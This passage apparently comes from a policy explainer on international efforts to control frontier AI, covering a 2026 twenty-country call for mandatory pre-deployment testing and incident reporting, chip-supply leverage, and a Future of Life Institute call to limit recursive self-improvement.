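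Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked for mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluators with enough access to assess risks, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also proposed that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

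Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories, and the call doesn't mention using AI for AI research. But the signatories have some influence over the supply of chips. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips.

In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. He also asked governments to invest in hardware verification for a future agreement that includes both the United States and China. Other countries could fund that work now, without waiting for the two governments to agree on what the hardware should verify.
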